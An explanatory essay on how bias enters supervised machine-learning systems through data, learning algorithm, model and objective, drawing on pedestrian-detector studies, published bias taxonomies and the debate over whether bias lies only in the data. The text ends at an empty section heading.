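# Where Bias Enters a Machine-Learning System: Data, Learning Algorithm, Model and Objective

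## The supervised learning pipeline and the meanings of bias

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to predict answers from examples labeled with the right answer. Banks use it to score loan applications, and carmakers use it to detect people in camera images. Such a system can be wrong far more often for some people or situations than for others. Engineers, lawyers and journalists all call this "bias", though they often mean different things by the word. The cause may lie in the examples, the learning procedure, the kind of function it fits, or the rule that scores mistakes.

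### A pedestrian detector, from street to car

A pedestrian detector takes a picture from a car's camera and returns a set of rectangles around the people it finds, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) describe in unusual detail how they made several such detectors. They drove a camera through 31 cities in 12 European countries, recorded 53 hours of video and kept every 80th frame, or one every four seconds, which left just over 47,300 pictures. Annotators drew a tight box around every visible person, more than 238,200 in all, and a separate team checked their work. The boxes are the labels, the answers attached to the pictures. The pictures and labels make up the dataset D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, where xᵢ is a picture and yᵢ its boxes.

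The team used 60 per cent of the images for training, 10 per cent for validation and 30 per cent for the final test. They split the recordings only at moments when the car was moving faster than 7 km/h, so that a pedestrian standing beside it at a red light would not appear in both the training and the test images. Testing the detector on pedestrians from its training images would make its score too high.

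The detector is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares them to knobs, which a learning algorithm turns during training. Braun and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time to calculate how the loss (a number for how wrong the current output is) would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For Faster R-CNN, one of their detectors, they repeated this 270,000 times and reduced the step size twice along the way. They kept the saved version that did best on the validation images and ran only that one on the test images.

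In the test, a detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with the annotators' box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. The miss rate is the number of people missed divided by the number present. It depends on the confidence threshold for accepting a detection, since a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Braun and colleagues therefore averaged the miss rate over a range of false-alarm levels, from one per hundred images to one per image. Their best all-round version had an average miss rate of 8.1 per cent for people more than 40 pixels tall and mostly visible, and 33.9 per cent for people with between 40 and 80 per cent of the body hidden.

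The last stage is use. Braun and colleagues note that driver-assistance systems get by with detecting about 90 per cent of pedestrians, as long as there are almost no false alarms, because a driver is still watching the road. The same function with the same miss rate is much worse in a car without a driver.

### Empirical risk minimisation

Most supervised training follows one principle, empirical risk minimisation:

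f̂ = arg min_{f ∈ F} (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In the formula, f(xᵢ) is the function's output on the i-th picture. The loss L compares that output with the label yᵢ and returns a number that is lower for better answers. Summing over all n training examples and dividing by n gives the average loss. "Arg min" means the function in the family F for which this average is lowest.

The makers of a detector want a low average loss over the pictures the car will encounter later, which statisticians call the expected risk and write E[L(f(x), y)]. Nobody has those pictures yet, so the textbook *Machine Learning* (2018) treats the average over the training examples as a proxy for the average prediction error. The proxy is good only to the extent that the pictures in D resemble those the car will encounter on the road.

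The average loss also does not depend on who bears the errors. Suppose the training images show 1,000 people, 990 on foot and 10 in wheelchairs, and the loss is 1 for each person missed and 0 for each person found. Detector A misses 20 of the people on foot and nobody in a wheelchair, so its average loss is 20/1,000 = 0.020. Detector B misses 5 people on foot and all 10 wheelchair users, so its average loss is 0.015 and empirical risk minimisation selects it over A.

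The loss is rarely a plain count of mistakes. A count changes only in whole numbers, so a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves it the same and gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Engineers instead minimise a smooth substitute that falls gradually as the detector's confidence in the right answer rises, which means the measure used to train the detector differs from the one used to test it.

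### What people mean by bias

In statistics, bias is a property of an estimation method. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ, the error that remains after averaging over many repetitions. A roadside counter that reports 180 pedestrians on average when 200 pass has a bias of −20, and running it for longer will not change that. Variance, the other component of error, is the scatter of the estimates around their own average. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos (2012) defines a learner's bias as its tendency to keep learning the same wrong thing, and its variance as its tendency to learn random things regardless of the real signal.

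Statisticians often accept this kind of bias on purpose. Suppose a quantity's true value is 2 and an unbiased estimate of it has variance 4, so the average squared error is also 4. Halving every estimate centres the results on 1, a bias of −1, but reduces the variance to 1, so the average squared error falls to (−1)² + 1 = 2. The biased method is better here. Regularisation, which keeps a fitted function from following its data too closely, relies on the same trade of some bias for lower variance.

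Inductive bias is a separate meaning of the term and refers to the assumptions a learner brings to the data. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, in *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), trace it to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell. A learner needs such assumptions because the training examples alone cannot rule out a detector that stores every training picture, gives the stored answer for those, and reports an empty street for any other picture. This detector's average training loss is zero, the lowest possible under the formula above, but it would miss every pedestrian it met on the road. Domingos gives the example of 100 yes-or-no features and a million training examples. The answers for the remaining 2¹⁰⁰ − 10⁶ combinations are unknown, and without further assumptions no method predicts them better than a coin flip.

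A learner must therefore favor some functions over others before it has any data, for instance functions that give similar answers to similar pictures. If this preference is too weak, the learner can fit noise, and if it is too strong, the learner cannot fit the pattern. The preference can be useful even when the assumption behind it is false. Domingos describes an experiment in which logical rules generated the data, yet a simple method that wrongly assumed a straight boundary between the classes beat a rule-learning program on training sets of up to 1,000 examples.

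Most readers will take "bias" to mean unfair treatment of people. Hellström and colleagues observe that "bias in machine learning" used to refer to inductive bias, but in most published work it now refers to social discrimination.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, propose that bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard", a definition broad enough to cover all of these meanings. The standard may be statistical, such as the true value in a population, or moral or legal. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, add that the deviation must be systematic, which excludes deviations due to chance. Inductive bias also fits the definition, though a little awkwardly, because the standard is a learner with no preference among functions, and no useful learner meets it. Under this definition, the claim that a system is biased is incomplete unless the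 speaker names the standard.

Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh but intended for use across the United States. With the same code, the car may show no statistical bias when measured against driving in Pittsburgh but is biased when measured against driving nationwide, because it has learned local customs as if they were general ones.

Tests of real detectors show the same thing. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images that they had labelled by hand for gender and age. On average, the detectors missed 23.75 per cent of adults and 43.89 per cent of children. The gap between women and men was 1.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The detectors are therefore badly biased if the standard is equal miss rates for adults and children, but they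 pass if it is equal miss rates for women and men. The gender gap also varied with the time of day. It was only 0.09 points in daylight, but at night the detectors missed women more often by 3.37 points on average, and the difference was significant for six of the eight.

The standard for age is also debatable. Li and colleagues suggest that children fare worse because they take up less of the picture, and small objects are hard to detect. Comparing only children and adults of equal height in the image could well shrink the gap, and would help an engineer looking for the cause. But it seems the wrong moral standard, since being small doesn't reduce the danger to a child the car fails to detect.

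Standards can also conflict, and calculation alone can't determine which should take priority. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that guides how healthcare is allocated. Data that accurately record current practice would meet a statistical standard but help preserve any injustice in that practice. A designer might deliberately train on data that reflect a fairer distribution, accepting a statistical bias to remove a moral one.

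### Where one part ends and the next begins

The objective is the rule for which errors count in training and how much, and the loss L is the number it assigns to a single error. The learning algorithm is the procedure that finds the parameters. It includes the step size, any cap on how far a few examples can push the parameters at once (gradient clipping), the stopping rule, and regularisation. The model is both the form of function the designer chose, including its inputs and capacity, and the particular f that training produces.

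A paper's methods section often describes much of the learning algorithm in a line or two. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, trained detectors to distinguish users of wheelchairs, walkers and canes from other pedestrians. They used 50 passes through the data with early stopping, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.0001, a form of regularisation that pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at every step. None of these settings refers to pedestrians, but each can affect which f training produces.

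These boundaries are a convention, and other authors draw them differently. Domingos counts regularisation as part of the objective, and it is often written that way, as a penalty λ‖w‖² on the size of the parameters w added to the average loss. Here it belongs with the algorithm because, for a given set of parameters, the penalty does not depend on whom the detector misses. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the objective itself under "algorithm". Fazelpour and Danks also use different notation, writing L for the learning algorithm, whereas L here is the loss.

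The same choice can also be described as part of the data or part of the objective. When Braun and colleagues trained their best all-round detector, they marked people less than 20 pixels tall or more than 80 per cent hidden as regions to ignore. One can describe this as leaving such people out of the dataset or as giving them zero weight in the objective, and the calculation is much the same either way.

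These distinctions matter when someone tries to repair a system. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021), one of several published taxonomies of bias, opens with two invented cases. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague whose hiring model underrates women also adds more women to his data, but his model doesn't improve because his labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new examples carry the same prejudice. Both models were biased against women, but more data helped only the one whose bias came from a shortage of examples.

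### Groups of people and rare situations

Most studies of unfairness compare social groups, as Li and colleagues did. But a detector can also deviate systematically from a standard of safety in ways that depend on a person's situation rather than their social group, and this can harm anyone in that situation. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from the EuroCity images and sorted the results by posture. The detectors tended to miss people more often when their legs were together, when they were side-on to the camera, as people crossing the road usually are to a driver, or when something hid part of the body, especially the legs. Even the detector with the fewest misses, which overlooked 5.6 per cent of people at a modest confidence threshold, had a miss rate nearly seven percentage points higher for people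 with a hidden knee than for those with the knee in view.

Comparisons between groups can miss this kind of harm. Fazelpour and Danks distinguish harms that favour one group over another from harms that leave everyone worse off. The scoring rules in the EuroCity benchmark ignore people who are sitting or lying down, so a detector is not penalised for overlooking someone lying in the road. If it overlooks men and women in that position equally often, a test of gender fairness will not reveal the problem either. Defining bias as a systematic deviation from a stated standard covers deviations tied to a group and those tied to a situation, including near-misses, in which a pedestrian only just escapes injury.

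Wheelchair users are both a social group and an uncommon shape for a detector. Liu and colleagues note that several widely used driving datasets label pedestrians without recording whether they use a mobility aid. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a study of traffic signals that adapt to slower walkers, reports the same gap in the PIE and JAAD video collections, which have no labels for elderly people, wheelchair users or children. With these labels alone, researchers can't measure how often a detector misses a person in a wheelchair.

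## How researchers classify the sources of bias

A researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women needs to know where the fault arose before she can choose a remedy. Researchers have proposed many taxonomies of bias to help locate such faults. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) lists more than forty possible sources, starting with a careless literature search. Three taxonomies, from 1996, 2017 and 2021, cover most sources of bias, and a book from October 2026 extends the 2021 taxonomy.

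### From three categories to nine

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) calls a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes systematic errors that treat nobody unfairly, so it is narrower than the one in Danks and London's *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*.

"Bias in Computer Systems" (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) distinguishes three types of bias. Preexisting bias comes from society, or from the people who commission and design the system, who may be unaware of it. Technical bias comes from the technology, for instance a screen too small to show every option, or a formula that captures an ambiguous concept badly. Emergent bias appears only when people use the finished system, often because the users or the setting differ from what the designers expected. One example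 is an airline reservation system that treats domestic carriers fairly but puts international airlines at a disadvantage once they join.

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that emergent bias describes the risks of machine learning almost perfectly. That description fits a model whose surroundings change after release, but not a hiring model trained on prejudiced ratings, which is biased from the start. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) concludes that statistical analysis of a dataset can reveal preexisting bias reasonably well, but that finding technical and emergent bias requires studying the setting where people use the system.

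The three types can be hard to apply. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) describes Street Bump, a phone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to the system that allocates road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they sent more reports. Stinson finds it hard to say which type of bias this is. It might be preexisting, because phone ownership was unequal before the app existed. It might also be technical, because the app needs a certain kind of phone, or emergent, because users lacked something the designers had assumed they had. An engineer would learn more from being told that the reports leave out poorer streets than from the name of the type.

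Danks and London follow the engineering more closely and identify five sources of bias. Training data bias is the problem in their example of a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh. Algorithmic focus bias concerns which information the algorithm uses. If the law forbids a lender to use a variable that helps predict repayment, the designer must either break the legal standard or accept less accurate predictions. Algorithmic processing bias arises in the calculation, as when regularisation deliberately pulls an estimate away from the data. Transfer context bias appears when someone uses a system outside its intended setting, such as an American self-driving car in Britain, where traffic keeps left. Interpretation bias occurs when users misread an output. For example, a monitoring system might score people for "surveillance value", and its operators might think a high score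 means that someone is behaving suspiciously when it only means that the system could not reliably identify the person.

Danks and London also pointed out that one bias can offset another. If engineers know how their sampling distorts the data but can't correct the sampling, they can build the opposite distortion into the processing. The system as a whole may then be unbiased, even though its data and its processing are each biased.

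Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, followed the order in which people build a system and named six sources of harm:

- **Historical bias:** the data accurately record a world that the designers would not want to reproduce. In 2018, 5 per cent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women, and an image search for "CEO" could match that figure exactly and still reinforce a stereotype.
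- **Representation bias:** some people or situations are too few in the data for the model to learn them well.
- **Measurement bias:** features or labels record the intended quantity badly, or differently for different groups.
- **Aggregation bias:** one model serves groups for which the relation between input and label differs.
- **Evaluation bias:** the test data or the measure of success do not suit the people who will encounter the system.
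- **Deployment bias:** people use the system for something other than its purpose, as when a court takes a tool that predicts reoffending and uses it to help set the length of a sentence.

In the 2021 version, Suresh and Guttag added a seventh category, learning bias, for modelling choices that widen performance gaps between different examples. One such choice is compressing a network to save memory, which did not fit well into any of the original six categories. To illustrate evaluation bias, they noted that dark-skinned women made up 7.4 per cent of the images in one common face benchmark and 4.4 per cent in another, so a program could do very badly on this group and still score well.

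*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) extends the list to nine to cover systems that look up documents and store information about their users. Retrieval bias arises when the search step favours well-documented subjects and languages. Someone who asks about a welfare benefit in Santali, an Indian language with very little digital text, may get an answer drawn from an English circular, or no answer at all. Memory bias arises when a system stores a guess about a person, such as "likely low income", and uses it in every later conversation.

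Darapaneni and colleagues count nine sources of bias, though their table has ten rows. They credit the first seven to Suresh and Guttag, but they drop evaluation bias and add labelling bias, which comes from the annotators, and feedback bias, in which a model's predictions shape the data for its next round of training. Dropping evaluation bias matters because a flawed test can conceal every other kind of bias.

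Set against the parts of a supervised system, the four schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Where bias enters | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Danks and London | Suresh and Guttag | Darapaneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Preexisting | Training data | Historical, representation, measurement | Historical, representation, measurement, labelling |
| Learning algorithm | Technical | Processing | Learning | Learning |
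| Model | Technical | Focus | Aggregation; partly learning | Aggregation; partly learning |
| Objective | Technical | No separate category | Learning | Learning |
| Testing or use | Emergent | Transfer context, interpretation | Evaluation, deployment | Deployment, feedback, retrieval, memory |

### Where the schemes disagree

Suresh and Guttag classify the objective under learning bias, along with the training procedure and model compression. They advise anyone who finds learning bias to examine both the objective and the learning process, which need very different repairs. For example, if a detector's training objective ignores people who are lying down, as the EuroCity scoring rules do, training does not reward the detector for finding them, even with a smaller step size or a larger network. Someone has to change which errors the objective counts. Danks and London have no category for the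 objective. Friedman and Nissenbaum's category of technical bias can include it, but that category also includes problems caused by small screens.

The American car in Britain can also be classified in more than one way. Danks and London call the problem transfer context bias if the makers intended the car for the United States, and training data bias if they intended it for the whole world, even though the car and its data are the same in both cases. Suresh and Guttag would apparently call it representation bias in both cases, since they use that term whenever the population behind the data doesn't match the population the system is used on. Whichever term applies, the makers must either collect British data or keep the car out of Britain.

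Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski do not count historical bias as a bias, because they define bias as systematic error and exclude real, well-studied differences between populations, however unfair. Darapaneni and colleagues begin their own list with a case that tests this view. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon built a tool to rate applicants for technical jobs and trained it on ten years of the company's hiring. The tool learned from an accurate record that the word "women's" on a résumé predicted rejection. Most of the disagreement disappears once the standard is specified, because the tool accurately summarized Amazon's past decisions but was biased as a guide to who would do the job well.

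A scheme can also sort biases by origin instead of location. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, trace 30 types of bias to societal prejudice, human subjectivity or technical limitations, a division similar to the 1996 scheme. They concede that knowing the origin alone isn't enough to decide how to intervene, so they also record the stage at which each type emerges, which is more useful than the origin for repairing a system.

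### Whether bias is only in the data

In June 2020, a picture spread on Twitter showing that PULSE, a face-upsampling tool, had turned a blurred but recognisable image of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", according to The Gradient. He wrote that the tool made everyone look white because its network was trained on mostly white faces, and that training the same system on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

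The strongest version of this claim is that changing only the data, while keeping the algorithm, model and objective fixed, changes which group the bias harms. This happens in the earlier example of two pedestrian detectors, where training selected detector B, which missed every wheelchair user, over detector A, which missed none. If the training images had shown 990 wheelchair users and 10 people on foot, and the detectors' miss rates had stayed the same, B would have missed about 990 people and A almost nobody, so the same rule would have chosen A.

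In 2019, LeCun had also shared a newspaper article arguing that biased data are easier to fix than biased people. His claim was narrower than many readers thought. According to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, he later wrote that he had meant only that the bias in PULSE came from data alone, not that all bias does.

Even for PULSE, the evidence is mixed. The tool's makers also blamed unbalanced data, but *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when they trained it on a more diverse dataset, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 per cent. Some gap seems to have remained, though the new dataset may not have been balanced. The artist Mario Klingemann argued that the face generator inside the tool could produce diverse faces, but that the tool's own algorithm failed to capture that diversity.

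A more general problem with the experiment is that changing the objective in the detector example reverses the result, just as changing the data does. If the original 1,000 people stay the same but each missed wheelchair user counts as a loss of 2 instead of 1, A's total loss stays at 20 while B's rises from 15 to 25, so training selects A. The data and the objective are both causes of the disparity, and an experiment that varies only one of them can't show that the other doesn't matter.

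Suresh and Guttag cite LeCun's tweet and object to its view of data as "a static artifact", cut off from the people and history that produced it, though they do not call the tweet false. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, went further and said that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics.

### Location and responsibility

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing where a bias enters a system with who is responsible for it. Stinson separates the two questions. A bias in the dataset doesn't show that the people who gathered the data were careless, and programmers with good intentions can build a biased model. On this view, calling an algorithm biased identifies where the bias enters without blaming anyone.

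The claim that an algorithm can be biased sounds absurd if "algorithm" means bare mathematics, but hardly anyone would deny it if the word means a whole system for hiring or policing. Stinson uses a definition between these two, in which an algorithm is a set of rules for a specific task. Under this definition, the same rules can be harmless for one task and biased for another.

Stinson's example is alphabetical order. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes by surname but were slow to hire teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people. She also once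 supervised an exam in a hall set aside for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students were Asian. Sorting by surname did no harm there because the hall had the same desks and lighting as the others.

The school boards had the right surnames, so there was no error in the data to fix. The case seems to reveal little about machine learning, as a defender of LeCun could point out, because a sorting rule learns nothing. Stinson also has examples closer to machine learning. When Britain cancelled its A-level exams in 2020, a statistical model adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever earned an A*, the model could not predict one, whatever the individual's record. Some pupils dropped from an A* to a C and lost university places. The exam records were complete, and Stinson considers them arguably less biased than teachers'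 grades. She places the fault in the model, which tied an individual's grade too closely to the school's history.

She also cites a 2021 demonstration by Ghadiri and colleagues, who used k-means, a standard method that divides points into k clusters and puts the centres where the total distance to them is smallest. Suppose two clinics are to be built on a road where 500 people live at kilometre 0, 500 at kilometre 10 and 10 at kilometre 30. With clinics at 0 and 10, the total distance travelled is 200 km, all of it by the last 10 people. With clinics at 5 and 30, those 10 would not have to travel, but the other 1,000 would travel 5,000 km in total. Minimising total distance therefore favours the first plan, although the data are complete and correct. Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective so that the smaller group received its own centre.

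Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a similar example from transport. A route planner that optimises traffic across a whole city might steer pedestrians away from one neighbourhood's shops. He attributes such inequality to how the objective interacts with the shape of the network, not simply to biased data.

None of this quite refutes LeCun, because the disparity still depends on how many people of each kind the data contain. If 1,000 people lived at kilometre 30, the ordinary objective would put a clinic there too. To test his explanation, researchers would need to train on equal numbers from each group, with equally good labels, and compare the error rates. Such experiments would be better evidence than more anecdotes. If the gap closed, LeCun's explanation would hold for that system. If it stayed open, the cause would lie in the algorithm,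 the model or the objective, or one group would be harder to recognise, as small children may be for a car's camera. Stinson cites weaker evidence that data are not the only source, from studies in which recommendation algorithms gave results more biased than their training data. The cause may well differ from one system to the next.

### Where research effort goes

In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) classified 95 studies from the software-engineering literature by source of bias, and a study could count under more than one heading. More studies addressed bias in the model (64) than bias in the data (34), and 13 addressed bias from the people who specify and design the software. The "model" heading covers structure, optimisation and regularisation, so the figures can't show how many of the studies concern the objective.

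Of these 95 studies, 75 aimed to find bias, 56 to reduce it and only 21 to explain it. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski had already criticized the field in 2023 for neglecting causes. Maghool and Ceravolo add that researchers often treat bias as an isolated problem, when it could serve as evidence of weaknesses in the data, the assumptions or the design. The choice of datasets may partly explain this neglect. The same census table of incomes was used in 48 of the studies and the same table of German credit records in 37, and researchers who download a finished table can't change how the data were collected.

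The surveys differ on the stage at which researchers and programmers most often address bias. Nepomuceno and Petrillo count 45 studies that work on a system after training, 33 before it and 30 during it. In working code, intervention during training is more common. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 44.8 per cent of the GitHub repositories reduced bias during training, while 20.7 per cent resampled the data. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) found that about half of the active open-source tools act during training, slightly more than act on the data beforehand. The surveys differ partly because Nepomuceno and Petrillo's "after training" category includes studies that only test a finished model.

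Researchers also study a narrow range of harms. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, finds that the field tends to think of bias in terms of gender. In Nepomuceno and Petrillo's sample, 56 studies dealt with fairness between groups and 36 with fairness between similar individuals. Harms that depend on a person's situation don't clearly fit either category.

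## Data: which people and situations are recorded

A dataset can bias a model even when every record is correct. The records may describe an unjust world, describe the wrong population, cover only part of the right one, or include few people from a group because that group is small. More data of the same kind helps with only some of these problems.

### Four faults in correct records

Historical bias is the hardest to see by inspecting the data, because it involves no error. Suresh and Guttag illustrate it with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words in language software. A program calculates them from large collections of text and gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. Embeddings built from one decade's text reproduce that decade's stereotypes, so "nurse" is close to words for women and "engineer" is close to words for men. Adding more text from the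 same decade would reproduce the stereotypes more precisely. Someone has to make a moral decision about which associations the software should have.

The other three faults are forms of representation bias. The target population, meaning the people a team sets out to collect data about, may differ from the people the model will serve. Data collected in Boston may poorly represent people in Indianapolis, or people in Boston thirty years later.

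Even with the right target population, a sampling method may reach some people more easily than others. The road-repair app Street Bump had this problem, and data on an infectious disease may cover only patients who seemed ill enough for further tests. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, is meant to represent all natural images, but about 45 per cent of its pictures come from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a study in which a program trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. In genetics, *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* (Barbosa da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of participants in studies linking genes to disease have been of European descent, compared with 16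 per cent of the world's population.

A group can also be too small in a sample that matches the population exactly. If pregnant people make up 5 per cent of adults aged 18 to 40, a matching sample of 10,000 includes only 500 of them. The sample is statistically unbiased, but a model trained on it will probably still be less reliable for pregnant patients. Li and colleagues had this problem when they tested pedestrian detectors. They put the share of dark-skinned people in Germany at around 1 per cent, and they found so few in their European street pictures that they did not label skin tone there.

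### Why few examples mean larger errors

Suppose a model estimates the average resting heart rates of pregnant and non-pregnant adults from that perfect sample, and that heart rates within each group have a standard deviation σ of 10 beats per minute. The typical error of an average from n people is σ/√n. For the 9,500 people who are not pregnant, it is 10/√9,500, or about 0.10 beats per minute. For the 500 who are, it is 10/√500, or about 0.45, more than four times as large. Doubling the whole sample to 20,000 reduces both errors by about 30 per cent, but the ratio between them stays the same.

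Real models estimate many quantities at once, and they have few examples of a rare group in a rare situation. In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 people used wheelchairs. If a fifth of the pictures showed night scenes, a detector would have only about two wheelchair users at night to learn from.

A small group also has little influence on the average loss, which is why training selected the detector in the earlier example that missed every wheelchair user. Giving each member of the group more weight, or copying the group's existing examples, addresses this lack of influence but adds no new information about the group. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) finds that over-sampling an under-represented group can even make a classifier more biased against that group.

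### Feedback loops

A model's decisions can also determine what its makers record next. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a factory that counts errors to measure work quality but monitors one site more closely than the others. Inspectors find more errors there, so managers monitor it even more.

Such a loop can preserve a false difference indefinitely or widen it. Suppose two workshops, North and South, each make 100 errors a month, and inspectors catch a share of each workshop's errors equal to its share of the inspection hours. North starts with 60 per cent of the hours, so inspectors record 60 errors there and 40 in South. If the manager divides next month's hours in proportion to recorded errors, the split stays at 60 to 40 indefinitely, and North always has 50 per cent more recorded errors than South. If she instead moves another 10 per cent of the total hours each month to the workshop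 with more recorded errors, then after four months North gets all the inspections and South has no recorded errors.

Every recorded error in this example really happened, but the manager would not learn from years of further records collected the same way that the workshops are equally good. The manager could find out by assigning some inspections at random. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. A robotaxi company that withdrew its cars from streets where they drove badly would have a similar problem, because its next training set would contain fewer pictures of those streets.

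### Skin tone and pedestrian detection

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, examined whether detectors recognise pedestrians of different skin tones equally well. "No one deserves to be hit by a car," Morgenstern said in Georgia Tech's *Research Reveals Possibly Fatal Consequences of Algorithmic Bias*, so developers have little excuse for blaming a detector's errors on historical bias, as a lender might blame its model's errors on past lending.

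The team used BDD100K, a public collection of street pictures from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The pictures had boxes around people but no record of skin tone, so the team hired workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to add it. The workers used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how easily it burns in sunlight. Types 1 to 3 made up the lighter group and types 4 to 6 the darker. Workers could also say that they couldn't tell, or that the box did not contain a person.

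In a first trial, even the same annotator often gave different answers when shown a picture twice, largely because many of the people were tiny. The team therefore kept only boxes around people that covered at least 10,000 pixels, such as 200 pixels tall by 50 wide. Three workers judged each person in the training pictures, and the team accepted a label if two of them agreed. This gave 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. The team labelled the test pictures itself, which showed 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

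The team scored detectors by average precision, which rises as a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. The score depends on how much the detector's box must overlap the annotators' box to count as correct. The team used thresholds of 50 per cent and 75 per cent overlap, and an average over ten thresholds from 50 to 95 per cent. They tested eight detectors trained on COCO, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, and trained another on BDD100K itself.

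| Detector | Overlap required | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight trained on COCO | 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| | 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| | Average, 50–95% | 59.2 | 54.6 | 4.6 |
| Trained on BDD100K | 50% | 90.2 | 89.9 | 0.3 |
| | 75% | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| | Average, 50–95% | 54.6 | 51.8 | 2.8 |
| Trained on BDD100K, triple weight on darker-skinned people | 50% | 91.3 | 90.6 | 0.7 |
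| | 75% | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| | Average, 50–95% | 55.8 | 53.9 | 1.9 |

The gap is large under the strict standard and almost disappears under the lenient one. The detectors mostly found darker-skinned people but drew less accurate boxes around them. Georgia Tech reported that the models were nearly 5 per cent less likely to detect darker-skinned pedestrians. That figure seems to come from the 4.6-point gap in the averaged score, which isn't a difference in the chance of detection. Drawing a box badly is a different failure from overlooking a person, but it could still matter if a car uses the box to judge where the person is standing.

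Wilson and colleagues also checked whether crowding or time of day explained the gap. Removing people who were partly hidden increased the strict gap for the COCO-trained detectors from 11.2 to 12.5 points, so crowding doesn't explain it. For the detector trained on BDD100K, the gap in daytime pictures was about the same as in the whole test set. At night that detector did better on darker-skinned people, but the night pictures included only 15 of them.

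The imbalance in BDD100K can't explain the gap for the eight COCO-trained detectors either, because they weren't trained on those pictures, although COCO may have its own imbalance. To see how much the smaller group's weight mattered, the team retrained the BDD100K detector, multiplying the loss on darker-skinned people by 2, 3, 5 or 10 in the part of the network that classifies and adjusts boxes. Scores rose for both groups. The averaged gap shrank from 2.8 points to about 2, and the strict gap stayed between 5 and 6. Georgia Tech wrote that the team was able to correct the inequity, but the paper claims only a partial improvement. The improvement is also small compared with the variation between training runs.

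The small size of the test is a more serious weakness. The authors calculate that a score based on 100 darker-skinned people could be off by 17 points, and the score for the lighter group by about half as much. To confirm a true gap of 5 points, they would need about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. They are somewhat reassured that the gap appears across different models and learning rates, but all the models were tested on the same 100 people, who may have been unusually hard to box accurately. The gap also appears in the larger set of training pictures, which is better evidence.

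Li and colleagues later used the same 3,513 skin-tone labels to test eight other detectors, counting a person as found if the detector's box and the labelled box overlapped by more than half. On average, the detectors missed 30.15 per cent of lighter-skinned people and 29.71 per cent of darker-skinned people, a gap of 0.44 points. None of the four detectors designed for pedestrians showed a significant difference. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by between 2.17 and 3.90 points. At night, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often by an average of 3.16 points, but this gap was not statistically significant.

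The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Neither found that research detectors generally miss darker-skinned pedestrians when a loosely fitting box counts as a detection. Both studies covered only people who appear large in American street pictures, and detectors may perform differently on people further away.

### Children, rain and wheelchairs

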